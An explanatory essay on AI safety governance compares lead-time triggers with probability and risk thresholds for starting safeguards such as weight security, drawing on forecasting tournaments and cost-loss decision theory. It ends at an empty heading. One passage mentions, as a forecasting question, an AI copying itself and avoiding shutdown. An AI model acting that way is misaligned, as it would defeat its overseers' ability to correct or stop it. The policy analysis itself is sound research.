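# Using shrinking lead-time estimates rather than probabilities to trigger AI safeguards

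## What does it mean to trigger safeguards on lead time?

A lead-time trigger is a rule for deciding when the developer of an advanced AI system must strengthen its safeguards. It uses two estimates. The lead time is how long it will be until AI gains a specified dangerous ability. The response time is how long the developer needs to design, build, test and deploy safeguards against that ability. Once the lead time has shrunk to the response time plus an allowance for error, the developer must start work on the safeguards, even though no model has the ability yet.

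Safeguards are measures that lower the risk from a capable model, such as filters against misuse, monitoring, a delayed release, or protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run). Some are quick and cheap, but protection against the intelligence service of a major state is slow and expensive. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for that level of protection. Its first version is devoted to requirements that companies must plan years in advance, such as specially constructed facilities and hardware procurement. Chips with the necessary security features take years to develop, and a company that wants them has to approach the chipmaker before the design is fixed. AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks the safety practices of AI companies, puts the minimum at about a couple of years,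 with anything faster "likely prohibitively expensive". These estimates come from people who want companies to start now, and nobody has yet measured how long the work takes. Still, if a safeguard takes two years to build and a company starts only when a test reveals the danger, the safeguard will be ready two years after it is needed.

### If-then commitments

Most of the promises that AI companies have made so far depend on what a model can already do. Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the general form: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays deployment or development if they are not. Capability X is a capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which the people making the promise judge stronger safeguards necessary. (Karnofsky, who discloses that he is married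 to Anthropic's president, calls it a tripwire.)

His main example of a threshold is the ability to advise a malicious person, interactively, well enough to give that person a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. He imagines someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise; a "substantial" chance might be anything above 10 percent. Once a model reaches this threshold, its developer may offer it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to extract such advice, and may store it only where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should neither deploy nor keep the model, which in practice probably means pausing development when warning signs appear.

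Nobody can directly test whether a model can guide an amateur through producing a weapon, so developers test something easier, such as whether it can answer hard biology questions. A model that fails is presumably far from having the dangerous capability, but passing doesn't settle whether it does. Karnofsky's follow-up, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), therefore proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. In one such test, the model would guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as producing the weapon. If the model passes, he argues, developers should assume a strong possibility that it has the dangerous capability and act accordingly.

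Much of the appeal of if-then commitments is that people can support them without agreeing on when dangerous abilities will arrive. In *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, Painter (2025), policy director of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for such abilities, argues that people who think they are far off have no reason to object, because if they are right the commitment will never require anything of them. The approach has also had some effect. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers applied heightened safeguards in 2025 because a new model had set off an early warning or because they could not rule out that it had crossed a threshold. They could do this because they had safeguards ready to apply, though these would not have included security against a major state.

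Karnofsky reserves if-then commitments for safeguards that are burdensome or need long preparation, since a developer can adopt quick, easy ones as soon as a risk looks even somewhat plausible. But the longer a safeguard takes to prepare, the later a trigger based on observed capability comes relative to when preparation needed to start.

The delay clause is meant to deal with this. If the developer keeps its word, a late trigger leads to a long stop, and the harm never happens. That is reassuring only to the extent that the developer is likely to stop, and Painter thinks it quite likely that developers will feel pressure to break through their own thresholds because a rival is doing so. A stop also can't undo a theft that has already occurred. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, raises a similar worry about a related scheme, in which auditors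 block a model until its developer has argued convincingly that it is safe. He compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is may find that the brakes are weaker than expected.

Developers have a partial remedy in the early-warning evaluation, a test set easier than the threshold itself so that a model passes it some time before becoming dangerous. But a buffer fixed in units of ability gives less warning when progress is faster. Anthropic's 2023 policy, as Karnofsky quotes it, aimed for a sixfold buffer in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of training methods. If effective compute grows fourfold a year, that buffer lasts about fifteen and a half months. If it grows tenfold a year, the buffer lasts about nine months, which is too short for a safeguard that takes twelve.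 A developer therefore has to estimate time to know how much warning the buffer gives.

### Five kinds of trigger

A trigger is the condition under which a promised action becomes due. Proposals for AI safeguards use at least five kinds of condition, which differ mostly in what someone must know to apply them.

| Trigger | Safeguards become due when | What somebody has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | training a model takes more than a set number of arithmetic operations | the number of operations |
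| Observed capability | a model passes a test for the threshold, or an early-warning evaluation | what the model can do at its best |
| Estimated risk | the estimated probability of a harm of stated severity passes a limit | how likely the harm is, given the model, its users and its safeguards |
| Lead time | the estimated time to the threshold is no longer than the response time plus a margin | when the capability will arrive, and how long the safeguards take |
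| Excess shortening | the lead time falls by more than the passing of time accounts for, by some set amount | two comparable estimates for the same threshold, made at different dates |

Compute is the easiest trigger to measure and the least informative. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted and human researchers directed and checked, calls compute thresholds comparatively observable but crude. The same amount of compute can produce quite different abilities, and developers have an incentive to stay just under the threshold. Capability tests are more directly related to the danger, but they measure only what existing models can do. The remaining three triggers all depend on judgements about things that have not happened yet, expressed either as a probability of harm (a risk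 threshold) or as a date.

### The basic rule

Write L for the lead time, R for the response time and M for the margin, the extra time that allows for error. The rule is to act when

L ≤ R + M.

Suppose a set of safeguards takes 12 months to prepare and the developer adds a margin of 6 months. Work must then start once the estimated lead time falls to 18 months. In January, the developer's forecasters estimate that the threshold is 30 months away, so work doesn't have to start yet. In May, after an unexpectedly strong new model, they cut the estimate to 17 months, so work must begin.

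If the January estimate had fallen by only one month for each month that passed, the work would have become due the following January. Instead, the estimate fell by 13 months in 4 months, and the other 9 months are excess shortening. A developer that used excess shortening as its trigger would respond to those 9 months even if the estimate were still above 18 months. Under the basic rule, they matter only because they brought the estimate below 18 months.

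If the May estimate is right, the safeguards will be working five months before they are needed. With a trigger on observed capability, the developer would begin in month 17 and finish in month 29, and would have to spend that year either pausing or operating without the safeguards. If the forecasters are badly wrong and the capability reaches the threshold after only 9 months, the lead-time rule leaves a gap of three months, compared with twelve under the observed-capability trigger. If the capability instead takes four more years, the developer will have spent money and staff time on safeguards long before it needed them, when it could have used both elsewhere.

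Beginning the work is enough only while L is at least R. If the May estimate had been 10 months, a 12-month job would have finished too late even if it had started immediately, and the developer would also have had to make L longer by slowing its own progress. Much of the public argument in 2026 has been about slowing down. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that society may need "the option to buy time" to develop security measures and oversight. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spend it on safety work. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) included speed limits among its proposed principles for legislation.

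A developer can also shorten R by preparing in advance, as with top-level security. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029, and then to switch it on within six months of deciding to. The response time is therefore about six months for a company that already has the buildings and chips, but years for one that doesn't. A sensible scheme might apply the rule twice, first with the long response time to decide when to start construction, and again with the short one to decide when to switch the system on.

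Both L and R are uncertain. L is a single number taken from a range of possible dates, and using a cautious percentile makes safeguards due sooner than using the median. R can be just as uncertain, especially when the safeguard is a research result that nobody has yet. In a scenario from *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of an AI company, safety research must halve the monthly risk of catastrophe nearly six times to bring the final model under a fixed ceiling. Each halving takes 2.9 months if the research gets all of the company's computing power, so the research takes at least 17.2 months, well within the 30 months allowed for development. But that speed is based on one group's judgements, since nobody has measured it in these units. At half the speed, the research would take at least 34.4 months, which would miss the deadline and exceed the original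 estimate by far more than a six-month margin could cover.

### What lead time is easily confused with

People who write about AI also use "lead" for the distance between competitors. Westover writes that the United States has a lead of several months over China, and Gan uses the word for the number of months a company can fall behind schedule before a rival might overtake it, which is twelve in his scenario. A long lead over a rival suggests that there is room to slow down, whereas a long lead time, in the sense of the basic rule, suggests that one need not act yet. Gan's 30 months combine the two, adding the 12 months of possible delay to 18 months of development at full speed.

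METR's time horizon is also given in hours and months, but it measures an AI's ability. It is how long a task takes a skilled human when the AI succeeds at it half the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a METR finding of "at least" 16 hours for the model Claude Mythos Preview, which does not directly measure how far away anything is. Converting a horizon to a lead time requires a threshold and a growth rate. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, a post on the forum LessWrong, supplies both. It proposes halting development when the horizon passes two months, and assumes that the horizon doubles about every 3.5 months, which it takes to leave roughly two years. Starting from 16 hours, that is about right if two months means 1,440 hours round the clock, which would take six and a half doublings, or 23 months, to reach. If two months means some 330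 working hours, the natural reading for a measure of human labour, the horizon would reach the threshold in 15 months. The safeguards in the example above would be due in five months on the first reading and immediately on the second.

Finally, lead time ends when a capability arrives, and harm may come later. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the date when a capable system first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from the dates of its wide use and its measurable effects on society. The gaps can be long. Electricity raised productivity in American manufacturing two to four decades after factories first adopted it. A labour ministry can reasonably wait for the later signs before it changes its policies, though it has to build the means to respond beforehand. A model that could help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists, because someone can steal or misuse it, so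 lead time for security has to be measured to the earliest of the three dates.

### Where the idea comes from

The lead-time trigger combines older ideas and does not appear to have originated in any single paper. One of these ideas is hazard planning, in which people facing floods or storms decide when to move by comparing the time left with the time they need. Another is the planning that companies already do around their own commitments. Karnofsky imagines a developer that expects the threshold capability "in N years" and reasons that it must staff its safety and security teams to be ready by then. This developer is reasoning about lead time but has made no promise about when to begin. OpenAI's 2023 framework, which Karnofsky quotes, went a little further, since the company would tighten security if its models had reached, "or are forecasted to reach", a high level of risk.

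The third part is forecasting, where the closest proposal is economist Jason Abaluck's *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (2026). It also starts from the concern that a trigger tied to achieved capability may take effect only after the dangerous transition. Abaluck would give AI forecasting models read-only access to each company's code, training runs and research notes, and have them estimate the chance of specified disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months. Regulators would step in when the chance passed a limit, most naturally with a pause. His trigger is a probability, however, and does not account for how long safeguards take to build.

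Putting a forecast into the trigger brings back a disagreement that the older if-then commitments avoided. Painter valued those commitments because people who disagree about the speed of AI progress could sign the same document. Under a lead-time rule, whoever sets the estimate of L decides when the spending starts. Sarma and colleagues are wary of automatic trip wires of any kind. They observe that AI systems have already passed professional examinations and exhausted tests meant to last for years, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They would rather use such indicators to prompt a fresh assessment. They also rate specific predictions of when human-level AI will arrive as weak signals, and the general movement of forecasts towards earlier dates as a robust one. These ratings concern how consistent and independent the signals are, not how accurate they are. But if they are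 right, the basic rule relies on the weaker signal, a particular date, while a trigger on excess shortening could use the stronger one.

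## What speaks for and against triggering on probabilities?

Regulators in many older industries set risk thresholds, which limit how likely a harm of a given severity may be. If an operator's estimate exceeds the limit, the operator must add safeguards and estimate again before going ahead.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give an example from American aviation, where failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Engineers can calculate this rate from the failure rates of the parts, although it is too low to establish by counting crashes. Suppose an aircraft becomes uncontrollable only if three independent systems fail in the same hour, and tests show that each fails about once in a thousand hours. The probability of all three failing is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000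 × 1/1,000, or one in a billion, which just meets the limit. If one fault could disable two of the systems together, the multiplication is wrong and the aircraft is more dangerous than calculated.

The British nuclear industry uses two limits for the yearly risk of death that a plant poses to a member of the public. A risk above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two limits, the general practice in such schemes is to keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. A plant with an estimated risk of 1 in 50,000 could operate, but its owner would have to keep looking for improvements.

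Even industries with good data disagree about how much risk to tolerate. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the limits that Koessler and colleagues cite range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year.

### How risk thresholds could work for AI

An AI company might promise that none of its models will raise the yearly chance of a successful biological attack by more than some fraction of a percentage point. Koessler and colleagues consider this kind of threshold ideal in principle because it concerns harm itself, whereas computing power and test scores are only proxies. But they think current risk estimates are too unreliable to be the sole basis for a decision. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also describes such estimates as unreliable, because AI developers, unlike the aviation industry, have few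 records of past failures and little understanding of how their systems fail.

Koessler and colleagues therefore want companies to use risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds. A company would first choose the level of risk it will accept. It would then map how a model's abilities could lead to harm, find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit, and work out which safeguards would bring the risk back down. That level of ability would become the capability threshold, and from then on the company would mostly test for the ability. The risk estimate is still one consideration among several, and a company might keep an existing capability threshold because it distrusts the estimate.

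They also see some room for using risk thresholds directly. Exceeding one could oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run further tests, without automatically stopping a release. This would help if a capability threshold had been set at the wrong level.

### What a probability is good for

The main argument for triggering on probabilities is that people can weigh them against costs. Suppose a catastrophe would kill a tenth of the world's eight billion people. At a probability of 1 percent, the expected toll is 8 million lives, and at 0.01 percent it is 80,000. A safeguard that halves the risk is worth a hundred times as much in the first case. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), a cost-benefit study of scientific progress, needs numbers of this kind to weigh the benefits of science against the danger of engineered pandemics. A lead time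 can't be used this way, because a developer who learns that a capability is 18 months away still doesn't know how much to spend on preparing for it.

Probabilities also put different hazards on one scale. Koessler and colleagues point out that capability thresholds for persuasion and autonomy, for example, may unintentionally correspond to quite different levels of risk, so that a company spends heavily on the smaller danger. With a common scale, the company can notice the mismatch. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public, compares AI with all other possible causes of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert attributes about two-thirds of the risk of such a catastrophe this century to AI if AI progresses rapidly up to 2030, and roughly 30 percent if progress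 is slow.

When events repeat, anyone can check the forecasts. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where an event that happens counts as 1 and one that doesn't counts as 0. A forecaster who gives rain a 70 percent chance scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry, and over hundreds of days the better forecaster is the one with the lower average. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, notes that this is difficult to apply to human extinction, where setting a deadline and waiting is "not wholly satisfactory as a tactic". He sees more promise in forecasting smaller losses of money and life, which people can observe and which might tell us about larger ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard on which leading AI models forecast AI incidents of several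 sizes as well as catastrophes.

Some evidence suggests that people disagree less about the smaller events. In the institute's 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62 percent chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70 percent. In the tournament described below, however, experts put the probability of extinction about eight times as high as superforecasters did.

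### Three objections

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make the best-known case against using such numbers in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by citing past cases, a theory or a personal track record, and that none of these works for AI existential risk. Their argument is about public policy, where a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation. They accept that forecasts may help companies make private decisions, so their argument applies fully to a trigger written into law but only partly to a voluntary company commitment.

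Insurers price a driver's risk by looking at similar drivers. The choice of comparison group (the reference class) changes the answer, but perhaps by only 20 percent. Elections and wars are harder to predict, but forecasters can still look at earlier ones. For extinction caused by AI, people have proposed animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as reference classes, but Narayanan and Kapoor think we can learn nothing from either about whether humans could lose control of a superintelligent system. Their objection seems right for extinction but is much less convincing for the narrower harms that Koessler and colleagues have in mind. Reported losses from cybercrime in the United States were $10.3 billion in 2022 and nearly $21 billion in 2025, so a threshold for AI's contribution to these losses could start from that record, even if separating out the contribution is difficult.

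A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, from which they can extrapolate the frequency of large ones, and they can use physics to calculate how large an impact would ruin agriculture worldwide. No comparable data or theory connects AI progress to extinction. A developer could instead reason step by step about a particular harm. Koessler and colleagues suggest separate estimates for each stage of a biological attack, from the idea to the release. This makes the reasoning easier to inspect, but the errors multiply. If a developer underestimates the probability of each of five stages by a factor of two, the final probability is 32 times too low.

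The track-record objection is that past scores may not show whether a forecaster estimates rare dangers well. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster F who always gives the true probability of an event, and a forecaster G who does the same but never goes below 1 percent. F is better because G badly overstates the probability of rare dangers. If they forecast separate sets of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an evaluator using the Brier score would need about a trillion forecasts to be 95 percent sure that F outscores G. The logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes more severely, but an evaluator using it would still need about a hundred million.

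Much of this comes from the set-up. F and G forecast different events, so luck outweighs the small difference in their skill, and they would differ on only one event in a hundred. If they forecast the same events, most of the luck cancels out, and roughly a hundred thousand forecasts are enough. If those events all have true probabilities below 1 percent, one or two thousand are enough. An evaluator could therefore hope to tell good forecasters from bad ones when the events are equipment failures or rare but recurring AI incidents. The objection still holds for extinction, which can't happen more than once.

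Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the published estimates are probably too high. People who worry about AI are more likely to join the field or take up forecasting, and the logarithmic score penalises forecasters infinitely for assigning zero probability to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster does better to err upwards. They conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. This conclusion goes further than their argument allows. If nobody can estimate the probability, nobody can say that it is low either, and a policy ought to hold up whether the risk is high or low. *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024), a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends using probabilities for rare events, including in policy.

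### What happened when forecasters argued about it

Hickman had also worked on the most thorough attempt to produce these probabilities, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022, according to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023). The participants were superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts) and experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. Williams, who co-wrote one of the institute's later posts, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. They forecast alone, then discussed their estimates in teams, and could earn money for persuading others as well as for accuracy.

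| Chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

How much the gap between the two groups' estimates matters depends on where the limit is set. The superforecasters' median is about 1 in 20,000 a year when spread evenly over the 78 years to 2100, and the AI experts' is about 1 in 2,600. By the standards of British nuclear regulation, the experts' estimate is unacceptable, while the superforecasters' falls in the middle band, where an operator may continue but must keep reducing the risk. Both are far above the broadly acceptable level. So both medians would support taking precautions, but only the experts' would support stopping.

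Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that in four months of discussion, neither side materially changed the other's view. They suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more when any embarrassing result was further off. Consistent with this, the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run.

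The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in 2023 with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that over eight weeks, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the disagreement. The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI had dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown, but the answer was expected to close only about 5 percent of the gap.

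These people are not a random sample. Readers commenting on the 2023 announcement noted that about half of the tournament's experts dropped out, and that 42 percent of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. The effective altruism movement has a strong interest in existential risk. The wording of a question can also change the estimates. When the institute asked members of the public for odds ("1 in so many") instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk fell about a millionfold. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, who were more used to probabilities, but the tournament didn't test that.

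Other groups give different estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5 percent in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, while the audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave about 50 percent. If a company tied its safeguards to the probability of disaster, the trigger would in practice depend on whose estimates the company chose.

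### Do dates escape these objections?

Lead-time estimates have more past cases to draw on, because AI systems have crossed many capability milestones and forecasters can study how quickly they did so. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer milestone forecasts, which they consider "more achievable and meaningful" than forecasts of extinction, partly because a record of predicting milestones is evidence of skill at predicting the next one. A forecaster who is wrong about a test in March can learn from the error before forecasting another in June. The tournament included milestone questions that have since resolved, so its participants now have a record on AI progress, though not on extinction.

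A lead time also requires less theory. A developer can estimate when a capability will arrive without knowing how many people would misuse the model, how competent they are or how well society would defend itself, all of which it needs to know to estimate a probability of harm. Readers of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay also raised the problem, in the comments, that the chance of a disaster depends on what people do to prevent it. If forecasters expect a company to install its safeguards, their estimate falls, perhaps below the limit that was supposed to trigger those safeguards. A probability trigger therefore has to specify which safeguards the forecasters should assume. Lead time is less circular because a misuse filter doesn't delay the underlying capability, although a decision to slow development does.

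The milestones people can score are often not the ones that matter. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a Metaculus question on whether machines will match human intelligence before 2040, to which more than 1,300 forecasters collectively gave a 96 percent probability. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little for policy, because the question defined intelligence by performance in graduate exams. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* used a looser definition. It asked its 2026 panel when artificial general intelligence would exist, and resolved the question by whether more than half of the panellists agreed that it did. That can be scored, but it measures a change of opinion.

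Karnofsky's weapons threshold is even harder to score because nobody can run the real test, so nobody may ever know when a model crossed it. If the trigger works and the developer slows down, nobody can fairly test the original forecast. Good scores on intermediate tests are evidence about the final date only if the intermediate steps resemble the last one.

Dates don't always reduce disagreement either. In the 2023 collaboration, both sides thought there was about a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. But the worried group's median estimate for when AI would replace humans as the main force determining the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The two sides agreed much more closely about the capability than about its consequences, which favours a lead-time trigger only if its threshold describes what a system can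 do and leaves out what will follow.

A company still has to decide which capabilities deserve a threshold and how much to spend before a model reaches one, and both decisions depend on how likely harm is. It can use the indirect method of Koessler and colleagues here, with a rough probability helping to place the threshold and the lead time then determining when work starts. A rough probability can help because the company places thresholds only occasionally and can allow generously for error. In the institute's 2026 survey, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves less time to adapt. The median expert put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 5 percent with rapid progress and 1 percent with slow progress. Those forecasters were already using something like lead time to estimate probabilities, and a lead time read off at a chosen percentile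 itself expresses a probability.

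## Is a lead-time trigger mathematically different from a probability trigger?

A lead-time trigger is mathematically equivalent to a probability trigger when both concern the arrival of the same capability. A developer might promise to start work once the 10th percentile of its forecast arrival date is no more than 12 months away, or once the chance of arrival within 12 months is at least 10 percent. Work would start on the same day under either promise. Risk thresholds are different because they use the probability of a harm, not of a capability arriving.

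### Why the two conditions are the same

T is the uncertain time until AI reaches the capability threshold. The basic rule uses a single number, L, from the range of values T could take. To keep the formulas short, R now stands for the response time plus the margin.

Let F(t) be the probability that T is at most t, so F(12) is the chance of arrival within 12 months. F never falls as t grows, because an arrival within 12 months is also an arrival within 13. The α-percentile of T, written q, is the earliest time at which F reaches α. If α is 10 percent, the forecaster gives the capability a 10 percent chance of arriving by time q.

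1. Suppose q ≤ R. F has reached α by time q and can't fall between q and R, so F(R) ≥ α.
2. Suppose instead that F(R) ≥ α. Then R is one of the times at which F is at least α. Since q is the earliest of those times, q ≤ R.

So q ≤ R exactly when F(R) ≥ α, whatever the shape of the forecast. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (Ben Bouallègue, Pinson and Friederichs, 2015) makes the same argument for weather. Someone who takes precautions at a 10 percent chance of rain can equally take them whenever the 90th percentile of the rainfall forecast is above zero. For arrival times the relevant percentile is a low one, because the danger is too little time rather than too much rain.

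### A worked example

Suppose the forecasters' median for T is 24 months and their uncertainty is lognormal, which means that the logarithm of T follows a bell curve. This shape suits arrival times because they can't be negative but can be very long. If the standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.8, one standard deviation multiplies or divides T by about 2.2, so the forecasters see roughly a two-in-three chance that T falls between 11 and 53 months. Suppose also that the safeguards take 12 months, including the margin.

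On the logarithmic scale, 12 months is 0.87 standard deviations below the median, since (ln 12 − ln 24) / 0.8 = −0.87. A bell curve has about 19 percent of its area below that point, so the capability has about a 19 percent chance of arriving within R. The 10th percentile is 1.28 standard deviations below the median, at 24 × e^(−1.28 × 0.8), or about 8.6 months.

| Percentile used as the trigger | Time to that percentile | Is it within 12 months? | Is 19% at least α? |
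|---|---|---|---|
| 50th (the median) | 24 months | no | no |
| 20th | 12.2 months | no | no |
| 10th | 8.6 months | yes | yes |

The last two columns always agree, as the proof requires, but the choice of percentile greatly affects when the trigger fires. A trigger on the median does not fire even though there is almost a one-in-five chance that the capability will arrive before safeguards begun today are ready. If the spread of the forecast stays the same, this trigger fires only when the median has fallen to 12 months, when that chance is one in two. A trigger on the 10th percentile would have fired when the median was still 33 months away.

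A developer could also get that earlier start from the median by adding another 21 months of margin. But the two methods give different start dates once the forecasters become more or less certain, because a fixed margin doesn't change with their uncertainty. If the log standard deviation is 0.4, the 10th percentile reaches 12 months when the median is at 20 months. If it is 1.2, the 10th percentile reaches 12 months when the median is at 56. A developer that uses a low percentile should use the margin only to cover delays in its own work, or it will count the uncertainty about T twice.

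### Where α comes from

Weather forecasters have a simple way to choose the probability at which to act, called the cost-loss rule. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, give the example of a governor who must decide whether to evacuate a coastal city ahead of a possible hurricane. Let C be the cost of evacuating and D the loss that evacuation would avoid. (Forecasters write L for the loss, but L already stands for lead time.) A governor who evacuates pays C whether or not the hurricane comes. One who doesn't evacuate pays D with probability p, which is pD on average. Evacuating is cheaper on average when C < pD, that is, when

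p > C/D.

If evacuating costs a tenth of the loss it avoids, the governor should order it once the chance of the hurricane exceeds 10 percent. If evacuating would avoid only half that loss, the threshold rises to 20 percent.

The same forecasts can therefore lead to different decisions. *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts in a cost-loss situation* (Gerlee, Lundh and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule to health officials who decide each autumn whether to prepare for a severe flu season. In five of the seven years the paper lists, one American model gave a severe season less than a 10 percent chance. It gave 38.5 percent in 2015 and 54.5 percent in 2017, the only year that turned out to be severe. An official with a threshold of 50 percent would have prepared only in 2017, as needed. At 30 percent, the official would also have prepared needlessly in 2015, and at 60 percent would never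 have prepared. One severe season is little evidence of the model's skill, though the example shows how much the decision depends on α.

The forecast's probabilities also matter. Palmer and Richardson compared decisions based on a single best-guess weather forecast with decisions based on an ensemble, a set of forecasts whose spread gives the probabilities. For rain of more than 5 mm in a day over Europe in the summer of 2014, the ensemble was more useful to every user. For users whose precautions cost very little or very much relative to the loss, the single forecast was no more useful than knowing how often that much rain falls. A trigger based on the median treats a forecast of AI progress as a single best guess. It is right only for a developer that considers being a month late exactly as bad as being a month early.

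The hurricane version doesn't quite fit safeguards that take a year to build, because a developer that starts today may still finish late and so not avoid the whole loss. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues describe a version that fits better, in which the user chooses how much protection to buy and pays for every unit too many or too few. For a developer the units are months. Let c be the cost of having the safeguards ready one month before they are needed, and d the cost of having them ready one month late. Moving the completion date a month earlier saves d if the capability would have arrived before that date, and costs c if it wouldn't. The best completion date is where the two balance:

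d × F = c × (1 − F), which gives F = c / (c + d).

So α is c / (c + d). If finishing a month late is nine times as bad as finishing a month early, α is 10 percent, and the developer should aim to finish by the 10th percentile. The developer should therefore start when the 10th percentile is R away, which is the same rule as the lead-time trigger. In the example, the 10th percentile is 8.6 months away and the job takes 12, so the developer has already missed the best starting date by more than three months.

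### What the cost-loss rule ignores

The rule treats the decision as now or never, whereas a developer can usually wait for the next model's test results. Jewson, Scher and Messori (2020), in *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?*, extend it to someone who has planned an event for Saturday. Cancelling on Thursday is cheap, cancelling on Friday costs more but comes with a better forecast, and bad weather on the day costs the most. If C₁ is the cost of acting later, the average cost of waiting is

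p′C₁ + (1 − p′)p̂D,

where p′ is the chance that the next forecast will call for action, and p̂ is the chance that the bad event happens anyway after a forecast that didn't. The organiser should act now only if that costs less. In tests on real temperature forecasts, this method generally led to better decisions than three simpler ones, although the best of those sometimes beat it.

Suppose that starting on the safeguards today costs $10 million, starting after the next model costs $15 million, and being unprotected costs $100 million if the safeguards turn out to be needed. The chance of needing them is 19 percent, so under the basic rule the developer should start now. But if the next model has a one-in-four chance of raising that figure to 64 percent and will otherwise lower it to 4 percent, waiting costs 0.25 × 15 + 0.75 × 0.04 × 100 = $6.75 million on average. That is less than $10 million,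 so the developer should wait. If a late start would cost $30 million instead, waiting costs $10.5 million on average and the developer should start now. The $30 million case is more realistic once the lead time is close to the response time, because the cost of a late start then includes any harm that occurs before the safeguards are finished. Waiting for information is therefore worth most when the lead time is still much longer than the response time.

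The rule also minimises the average loss, so it suits someone who will accept a small chance of ruin for a good average. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, lists this as one of the rule's two apparent deficiencies. The other is that the user must put a number on every consequence. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, shows the effect of focusing on the average with an example in which a hazard occurs on one day in 30 and precautions cost a tenth of the loss. A forecaster who wants the lowest average loss should raise false alarms on about 8 percent of safe days, but one who wants to limit the total loss in a very bad month should accept them on about 23 percent. Those figures are for repeated, independent events, and a developer meets each capability threshold only once, but the direction carries over. A developer that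 cares most about avoiding the worst outcomes should set α below c / (c + d).

The inputs are rough even in familiar fields. Gerlee and colleagues say that nobody can find an exact cost-loss ratio for a severe flu season, though officials should be able to estimate one from the costs of campaigns, hospital care and lost work. The loss from a month without safeguards against a dangerous AI capability is far harder to estimate. The rule also assumes that the forecast is well calibrated. If events that a forecaster calls 10 percent likely happen 20 percent of the time, someone has to correct the forecast before comparing it with α.

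### When the response time is uncertain too

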